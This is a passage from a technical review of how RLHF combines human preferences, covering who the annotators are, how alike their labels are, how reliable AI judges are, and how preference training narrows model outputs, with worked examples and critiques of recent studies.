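Group-conditioned training requires developers to name the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to. Small groups are also harder to serve, because the guarantee for each group depends on how many comparisons that group provides. A group that makes up 1% of users provides only 100 of every 10,000 comparisons.

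Personalisation goes further by adapting the model to each individual. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. Developers can train a small adapter for each user or describe the user's preferences in the prompt. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks.

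The claim that nobody loses holds in the example, where each group gets its favourite answer. It depends on the system knowing what each user wants and on an answer affecting only the person who asked for it. Gârbacea acknowledges other risks, including filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and value lock-in, where a system keeps serving a person's old preferences after those preferences have changed. The proposed safeguard is to allow personal variation only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

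### Who chooses the rule

Each rule in the table of outcomes for A and B reflects a view about fairness, and which view is right cannot be determined from the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a training loss as an implicit voting rule rather than a way to discover one correct reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise for society's preferences, and that some proposed alternatives are far from settled practice.

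Average utility has the longest tradition in economics, and Aouad and colleagues justify it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. But it requires comparing one person's benefit with another's. The model used by Gölz and colleagues makes this comparison by assuming that everyone has the same scale and the same β. If some people answer more decisively than others, that assumption makes them appear to care more.

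Counting every preference equally can also be defended, because it prevents people from gaining influence by holding extreme views or exaggerating them. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise the Borda count for neglecting strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gârbacea draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, but draws the broader point that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. Shirali and colleagues likewise call the choice of method a social and policy question. They favour average utility as a default but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

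For some questions, a shared standard is better than giving each person the answers they prefer, even if no rule for combining preferences is neutral. Shirali and colleagues give truth and safety as examples, where a widely accepted standard may matter more than individual taste. An annotator who wrongly believes that cooked rice keeps for a month may prefer an answer that agrees, and a model personalised to that annotator would learn the mistake along with their taste for short answers. A shared standard also lets users, journalists and regulators examine the same behaviour, which is harder when every user has a different model.

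Most of the disagreement is therefore about where shared standards should end and personal choice begin. Nearly everyone would let users choose the length of a summary but not the safe dose of a drug. The request for a video game about overthrowing the US government is harder to classify, because some people see it as a matter of taste in fiction and others as a matter of safety. A developer has to decide which it is before choosing how to combine their answers.

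## Who the annotators are and how alike they are

A rule for combining preferences can use only the preferences a developer has collected. The annotator pool, meaning everyone whose labels the developer uses, is far smaller than the group who will use the model, and often far more uniform. Similar annotators give similar labels, and developers often take this agreement as a sign of quality.

### Three ways for annotators to be alike

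Annotators may have similar backgrounds, such as the same country, age group or education, and may work from the same instructions about what makes an answer good. The developer may also have selected them because they agree with its own researchers. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 review, notes that developers measure how often annotators agree with experts and keep only those who agree often.

In the bank account example, 70 of 100 annotators chose the efficient answer and 30 chose the kind one. If these choices reflect settled values, two annotators picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The developer could raise this to 100% by recruiting only from a community that puts efficiency first, by telling everyone that "helpful" means informative, or by rejecting applicants who prefer the kind answer. None of these steps would make any annotator more careful, but the formula that converts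 agreement into error rates would show errors falling from 30% to zero.

Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers can even favour careless people. Suppose that everyone recognises the better answer on 60% of the questions in an entry test, and that the other 40% require a choice between efficiency and kindness. The researchers always choose efficiency. A careful applicant who always chooses kindness matches them 60% of the time. An applicant who shares their values but clicks the wrong answer one time in five matches them 80% of the time. A cutoff of 75% would therefore admit the careless applicant and reject the careful one.

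Agreement between annotators is a better guide to quality when a question has a right answer, such as how long cooked rice keeps. Developers can also check for carelessness without relying on opinions, for example by asking annotators to select a particular option.

### What a small pool misses

If a share s of the population holds a view, the probability that a random pool of n people includes nobody who holds it is (1 − s)^n. For a view held by 5% of people and a pool of 40, that probability is 0.95^40, or about 0.13.

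| Share of people with the view | Absent from a pool of 40 | Absent from 300 | Absent from 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 67% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 74% | 22% |

A larger pool of annotators is more likely to include someone who holds a minority view, but that person is still usually outvoted. If three randomly chosen annotators label each pair and the majority decides, a view held by 5% of annotators wins on only 0.7% of pairs. If each pair gets one label, annotators with that view provide 5% of the labels, but with a small KL weight the optimal policy almost never gives the answer they prefer.

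Real pools are not random samples, because people join through particular hiring platforms, in particular languages and for particular rates of pay. If people with the view held by 5% of the population are half as likely as others to join, they make up about 2.5% of applicants, and the chance that a pool of 40 has none of them rises to 36%. If they never use the platform, no pool recruited there will include them, whatever its size.

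### InstructGPT's annotators and other early pools

OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 remains one of the best-documented examples. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and none was 65 or older.

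Applicants took a screening test. The researchers checked how closely applicants agreed with them on how to rank model outputs and which texts were sensitive. They also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups each applicant felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, since the company could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. But the test measured that sensitivity partly by agreement with the researchers.

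The screening did not visibly increase agreement among the annotators. Those who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who took no test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Similar backgrounds and shared instructions may therefore explain more of the agreement than the screening does. But the two groups may have judged different outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of screening.

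The instructions probably affected the model directly. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. They also told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone following both sets of instructions could therefore give opposite labels to the same helpful but harmful answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as their annotators'.

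Anthropic's early annotators had more similar backgrounds than InstructGPT's but more freedom to disagree. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which examined what developers had published about six families of models, Anthropic used only annotators based in the United States for the 2022 research behind HH-RLHF. Of these, 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree. But Anthropic did not filter them by agreement, and it mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The annotators for OpenAI's earlier summarisation work were also more likely to be White and American than InstructGPT's, according to a voluntary survey of 21 of them in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

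Later annotator pools are harder to assess. Chalkidis found that OpenAI published nothing further about how it selected annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. He also found that Anthropic mentions data-work platforms in its later reports but doesn't describe the people on them. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare choosing annotators to sampling for a survey, where a narrow or undisclosed selection makes the results hard to trust.

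### Larger and more varied pools

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, the dataset with repeated ratings described earlier, to widen the range of people who give feedback. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they were recruited through the research platform Prolific and included samples of 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers ran separate studies in 33 other countries so that the platform's most active countries would not dominate. They gave participants no guidelines about what makes a response good. The pool still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

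On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, with little spread. Their ratings of whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. A pool of similar annotators is therefore likely to do less damage when judging fluency than when judging a political answer.

The ranking of 21 language models also changed with the people who judged them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model seven places lower among those in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

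Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups choose a model for everyone. They drew 100 people at a time from the US sample, selected the model those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited others. Models chosen only by men tended to serve the whole population worse than models chosen by a representative sample. Models chosen only by White participants appeared to serve the population slightly better on average, but served non-White participants worse. When the most popular model was among the options, usually four, it was the participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

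*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset, Community Alignment, collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares it with two earlier datasets.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
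| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Each HH-RLHF annotator supplied nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, so one person's habits could affect a noticeable share of the data. Only Community Alignment has enough annotators judging the same prompts to show how a group divides.

Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four responses, including some written to express opposite values. For example, one response to someone struggling with a loss might offer comfort through faith, and another might offer a secular reminder that healing takes time. Within every country, people differed widely in whether they chose traditional or secular responses, and in whether they favoured personal freedom or security. Recruiting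 from more countries therefore does not guarantee a wide range of views if the recruits within each country are alike.

Demographic quotas also do not ensure that a group's full range of opinion is present, although they make it less likely that the group is missing. Annotators' traits explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings, so two people who match on age, gender and ethnicity may still disagree about most prompts.

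A varied pool of annotators also needs varied responses to judge. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one, so annotators who wanted one usually couldn't choose it. To test how this affects training, the researchers used PRISM prompts and had GPT-4o stand in for annotators, choosing whichever response better matched a given set of values. Fine-tuning on its choices hardly moved the models towards those values, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When one model instead wrote four responses with instructions to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both chose the responses and judged the results, the experiment shows how the available responses affect training, but not how well the models would satisfy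 real people.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs of responses, so the two pools can be compared directly. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026) focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, which avoided the need for a rule to break ties within a pool. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, where the pools were the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5% of 246 cases.

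These percentages alone do not show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. If all four annotators came from one population in which each person had an 80% chance of choosing the more popular response, two pairs that each agreed internally would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. Comparing two groups from the same pool would measure this effect, but Jha reports no such comparison. The experts also disagreed with each other on half of all MultiPref comparisons, so chance could account for much of the difference.

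The win rates of the six language models in MultiPref are better evidence of a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed these rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. By a rough calculation, random differences between annotators would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

Despite these shifts, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Each win rate averages thousands of comparisons, so most individual disagreements cancel out, and the remaining shifts were too small to change the ranking. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between their win rates. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points.

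A longer leaderboard has smaller gaps and more neighbours. If six models are spread evenly over the same range of win rates, they are 4 points apart, and each neighbouring pair has about a 6% chance of swapping. Ten models are 2.2 points apart, and the chance for each pair is about 20%. With nine such pairs, the chance of at least one swap is

1 − (1 − 0.20)^9 ≈ 0.87,

or 0.86 without rounding, compared with 0.28 for six models and more than 0.99 for twenty. The calculation treats the swaps as independent. It also assumes even spacing, while two models in the real leaderboard were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. The real six-model board was therefore less secure than the figure of 0.28 suggests. A swap between two nearly equal models may matter little to a reader, but it would matter to a developer who has to release one of them.

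Jha suggests that reward-model training inherits the disagreement on individual pairs because it uses labels one at a time, but the study did not test this. A reward model also combines evidence from many pairs, so random differences between pools should largely cancel there too. It would still learn any consistent difference between pools, such as a stronger preference for detail among experts.

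### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether such differences affect the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering.

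Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression and probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not differences in average score. People within every group also disagreed widely. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

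The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results. The table shows the average differences between the trained models, where 0.01 is one percentage point. It also includes two comparisons between ways of recording or combining ratings.

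| Training data compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings instead of majority votes | Toxicity | −0.084 |

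The three group differences were statistically significant but modest. Training on everyone's five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Using all the ratings instead of a majority vote had more than twice the effect of switching between women's and men's ratings.

Conservative and Black participants had found the responses more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. People who find most responses acceptable may flag fewer problems for training to correct. The scoring method may also explain the result. GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, its standards may be closer to those of White and liberal participants. The differences are good evidence that the choice of annotators changes a model's behaviour, but they do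 not show that one group's ratings produce a better model.

### AI judges as a pool of one

A developer who replaces annotators with a single language model gets a pool that is uniform in all three senses. Every label comes from the same training and usually the same instructions, and developers often choose a judge for its agreement with existing human labels. In the sampling formula, a judge with one set of views counts as one annotator, however many labels it produces. If its view were drawn at random from the population, a view held by 5% of people would be missing 95% of the time.

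How closely a model judge agrees with humans also depends partly on which humans provided the labels. Jha ran three openly available models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google, on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. On pairs where a judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders, all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. With the other pairs included, the gaps shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and two of them were no longer clearly different from zero. Jha speculates that the gaps arose because the judges' own training used labels from crowdworkers.

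The judges are alike but inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the three judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of pairs. Changing only one judge's answer format altered its label on more than half of 500 pairs, with 146 labels moving from A to B and only 3 from B to A. Human annotators make mistakes too, but different people's mistakes partly cancel out. A bias like this pushes labels in the same direction, and asking the same judge again will not remove it.

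Developers can make AI judges less uniform by using several models or by asking one model to judge from different points of view. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o was fairly good at judging from different points of view, picking the response closer to a given set of values in 78% to 86% of the comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand. But somebody has to choose which points of view to include, and a developer may overlook one that nobody on the team holds.

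### When diverse labels are averaged

Recruiting a more varied pool of annotators is largely pointless if they disagree about the same answers and training averages their labels to produce one policy for everyone. Gârbacea gives the example of a pool in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications. A model trained on the average becomes direct, and the 40% get little from having taken part.

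A varied pool can still change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of users want qualifications in answers, but the developer recruits annotators from a group in which only 30% do. Averaging the annotators' judgements then produces a model that most users like less, and a representative pool would correct this. Kirk and colleagues found this kind of effect when only men chose the model for everyone.

The form of averaging also matters. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity.

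| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, perhaps because an average on a five-point scale still reflects one person's strong objection, while a majority vote discards it. Requiring full agreement may have done poorly simply because people disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, which would have left only about 260 of the 1,761 to train on. The experiment measured toxicity, not how well the models served people with minority views, so it addresses only part of the objection.

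A varied pool also allows other ways of combining preferences, since a developer needs labels from a group's members to train a separate policy for them or protect their interests. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend setting recruitment quotas and then reweighting the labels to match the intended users. If people over 65 make up 20% of users but 5% of annotators, each of their labels gets a weight of 4 and everyone else's gets about 0.84. Reweighting requires a record of who gave each label, and it cannot help a group that gave none. It also makes the result depend heavily on a few people. In a pool of 40, two annotators over 65 would carry a fifth of the total weight.

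## Narrower outputs after preference training

Researchers have repeatedly found that language models vary their answers less after post-training than before it. This loss of variety matters most for requests with many good answers, such as a slogan, a story or advice on a personal problem. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss preference training causes.

### Within one model and across models

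Narrowing within one model means that its repeated answers to the same prompt resemble each other, while narrowing across models means that different models give similar answers. Either can happen without the other. If ten models each tell only one joke about coffee, but each tells a different one, every model is repetitive although the group is varied. If all ten pick at random from the same ten jokes, each model's answers vary, but switching between models gives users no new jokes.

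To measure either kind, researchers usually convert each answer into a numerical embedding and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Its average over pairs of answers from one model measures narrowing within that model, and its average over pairs from different models measures narrowing across them. Researchers can also sort answers by their main idea and calculate the effective number of ideas, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. Two equally common ideas give 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.4.

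### From 62% to 99%

Suppose 62% of annotators prefer slogan A to slogan B. The Bradley-Terry gap between them is log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. Putting that gap into the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy gives

share of A / share of B = (starting share of A / starting share of B) × (0.62/0.38)^(1/λ).

If the starting model gives both slogans equally often, the policy gives A 62% of the time at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.5 and 99.3% at λ = 0.1. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, it would give B about once in 43 billion tries. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and reports that developers typically choose values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula also removes harmless variety. If people slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal policy uses that word nearly every time.

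The effect is just as strong with more options. Suppose the starting model gives ten slogans equally often, and annotators prefer one of them to each of the others 62% of the time but split evenly between any two of the rest. At λ = 1 the preferred slogan's share of outputs rises from 10% to 15%, but at λ = 0.1 it rises to 94%.

A large λ can still produce an unfair result, because it preserves any imbalance in the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. If the starting model gives A 99% of the time and 62% of annotators prefer B, the policy at λ = 1 still gives A 98% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it gives B 57% of the time. λ controls both how far the policy may depart from the starting model and how strongly it favours the majority.

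Amplification explains narrowing within a model better than narrowing across models. If 62% of one developer's annotators prefer slogan A and 62% of another's prefer slogan B, both models become repetitive but repeat different slogans. They would repeat the same slogan only if their training had something in common, such as annotators with similar tastes.

### Familiar text and shared training data

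Annotators may share a liking for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. They model the reward as

r = true quality + α · log(starting probability),

where α is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy is then proportional to

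(starting probability)^(1 + α/λ) × exp(true quality/λ).

With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the exponent on the starting probability is 6. If the starting model produces two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, the trained model produces them 92% and 8% of the time. Typicality bias and amplification compound because the same bias has a larger effect when λ is smaller.

To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from the preference dataset HelpSteer in which annotators had rated both responses equally correct. Responses that were more predictable to a base model (one without post-training) tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. Estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. This is good evidence that annotators favour predictable text, but equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a clearer response may also be more predictable. The estimates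 also can't be used directly in the policy formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

AI judges may also prefer predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a judge's apparent preference for its own writing turned out to be a preference for text it found easy to predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes what the model prefers when judging.

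The third possible cause is the text that models are trained on, rather than the preference labels. Developers use much of the same public text, and many also train on answers written by other models. A model can learn to describe time as a river from either source, before any annotator compares two metaphors.

| Cause | When narrowing should appear | Which answer should win | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
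| Amplification | During preference training | The one most annotators prefer | Change λ but keep the labels |
| Typicality bias | During preference training | Among equally good answers, the one the starting model already favours | Train on pairs matched for familiarity |
| Shared text | Before preference training | The one most common in that text | Compare models trained on separate text |

### Artificial Hivemind

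The best-known evidence of narrowing across models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, more than half of them for creative content. Using settings that allowed plenty of randomness, they sampled 50 answers to each of 100 of these prompts from more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail.

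Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a line of iPhone cases with phrases such as "sleek, without compromising", and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. The 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average.

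Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. When the researchers had a language model sort answers by idea, pairs with different ideas still had a median similarity of about 0.70. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for same-prompt pairs, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret, because the possible values run from 1 for completely distinct models to about 22 for completely interchangeable ones.

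In a famous example, Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time formed two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 of the original answers, they found that 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The answers were more concentrated on one idea than the original description implied, but the remaining answers contained many different metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

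Neither study has a human baseline. People often compare time to a river too, so models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

### Reward models where annotators disagree

Jiang and colleagues also collected unusually many human judgements per item. For each of 50 of the prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, giving 31,250 labels. People often disagreed. The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on how predictable each answer was to the model.

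The scores tracked human ratings noticeably less well when people considered the answers similar in quality, and also when people disagreed about an answer.

Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect reward model. Correlations shrink when answers differ little in quality, because there is less variation to predict. Disagreement also makes the human average less precise. If ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.28, twice as large as when the standard deviation is 0.7. A fairer benchmark would be how well ratings from half of the annotators predict the average of the other half on the same answers. The comparison also used average ratings, so it doesn't show whether a model could predict that an answer would divide people.

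### Before and after preference training

Researchers already knew before these studies that RLHF reduced variety. In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both when it summarized the same text repeatedly and when it summarized different texts. More recent work separates the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning, the step that usually comes first, in which a model imitates example answers.

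Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through several training routes. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning on average. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
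|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned to imitate reasoning written by only two other models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage. Instruct started supervised fine-tuning from the narrowed Think model but recovered some variety by learning from a broader mix of sources. DPO then removed much of the recovered variety. Preference training can therefore greatly reduce variety, but only if earlier stages leave some to remove. Some of the DPO labels came from a language model, so the study does not isolate the effect of human annotators' tastes.

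*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found the same early narrowing in four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 for most of the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts, and later training stages raised it only modestly.

They then looked for its source by fine-tuning a Llama base model on a small set of examples, including 30 metaphors to teach the format but none about the test topics. The model still developed strong favourites, such as comparing time to a river. Adding one example of its favourite metaphor for each topic raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but adding five to seven copies did.

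Even without fine-tuning, the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers when the prompt began with a cheerful "Sure! Happy to help." With a plain prompt, its metaphors were varied. Base models from two other families mostly compared time to a thief under the cheerful prompt. Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training reveals and strengthens habits from pretraining. But recent pretraining text contains many chatbot answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned these habits from people or from other models.

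Two other studies find a larger role for preference training. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. For a model from the Mistral family, the share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. This measure detects only a complete loss of variety, so it can miss a large earlier loss that still leaves two groups of answers. The share also varied between models, at 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model and 28.5% for a Qwen3 model, whose base version scored 1.0%.

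*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), by the same three researchers as the Olmo 3 study, compares training methods on one Llama model. The model learned to summarise Reddit posts and was then tested on news articles. Its diversity score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that early RLHF systems used. But when supervised fine-tuning had covered news articles, the score was about 0.30 with or without preference training. Fine-tuning on model-generated summaries gave a score of only 0.07, which supports the idea that synthetic data is a separate cause of narrower outputs.

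*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained Qwen and Llama models by asking them for stories and classifying the settings, characters and genres. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models generally wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones. The paper's experiments suggest that larger models imitate a narrow set of examples more closely.

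These comparisons show that shared text and supervised fine-tuning cause much of the narrowing, and that preference training often adds to it. They do not measure how much amplification and typicality bias each contribute to the added narrowing, because none varied λ or matched the preference pairs for familiarity.

### When narrowing is an improvement

When a model gives varied answers to a factual question, some of them are often wrong. If its answer for how long cooked rice keeps is sometimes three days and sometimes ten, training should make its answers less varied. Slocum and colleagues add that amplifying the majority's choice can correct annotators' mistakes, much as a majority vote would.

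Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. About 57% to 64% remained on maths problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions, so the correct answers to those tasks had also become more alike.

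Creative writing has no answer key, so the same calculation is impossible. An AI judge preferred the post-trained Olmo stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although they were 63% less diverse. Readers may well prefer any one of these stories but tire of them after reading several. If the judge favours familiar writing, its preferences also overstate the improvement.

Narrowing can do harm even on factual questions, because a wrong answer looks reliable when a model keeps repeating it. Developers often treat disagreement between samples as a warning that an answer may be wrong. Liu found that this method couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when all the samples agreed, though the probabilities of individual tokens still gave a weak warning. Repeated sampling also helps less when the samples are alike. On school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers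 raised the Olmo base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think version's by only 0.4, though Think started at 93% and had little room to improve.

### Recovering variety with prompts

If a model retains the less common answers after preference training, a different prompt may bring them out. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model for several responses and a probability for each. A model that always gives its most likely response will repeat the same joke each time it is asked for one about coffee, but will give five different jokes when asked for a list of five. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that models can state a probability distribution correctly and still repeat the same answer when asked to draw from it.

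The table shows diversity scores from *Verbalized Sampling*, averaged over several models. A score of 100% would mean that the responses had nothing in common.

| Task | One response at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added less. Human ratings of the jokes, on a scale from 1 to 4, followed the same pattern, rising from 1.83 to 2.93 with a list and to 3.01 when probabilities were added. In one test, the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, so much of the variety survives post-training.

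Simply rewording the prompt has a weaker effect on ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers could not be classified. Springer and colleagues found that prompts asking for variety helped but did not close the gap with base models.

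### Training for variety

Prompting leaves the work to users or to whoever designs the product. Slocum and colleagues instead change the training objective. The KL penalty combines two terms, one that rewards variety (entropy) and one that keeps the policy close to the starting model (cross-entropy). Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own weight τ:

maximise E[r] + τ · H(policy) − λ · H(policy, starting policy).

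For two answers, the optimal share of each is proportional to

(starting probability)^(λ/τ) × (share of annotators who prefer it)^(1/τ).

Standard RLHF sets τ equal to λ. In the slogan example with λ = 0.1, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers A's share from 99.3% to 92%, and setting τ to 1 restores the annotators' 62%.

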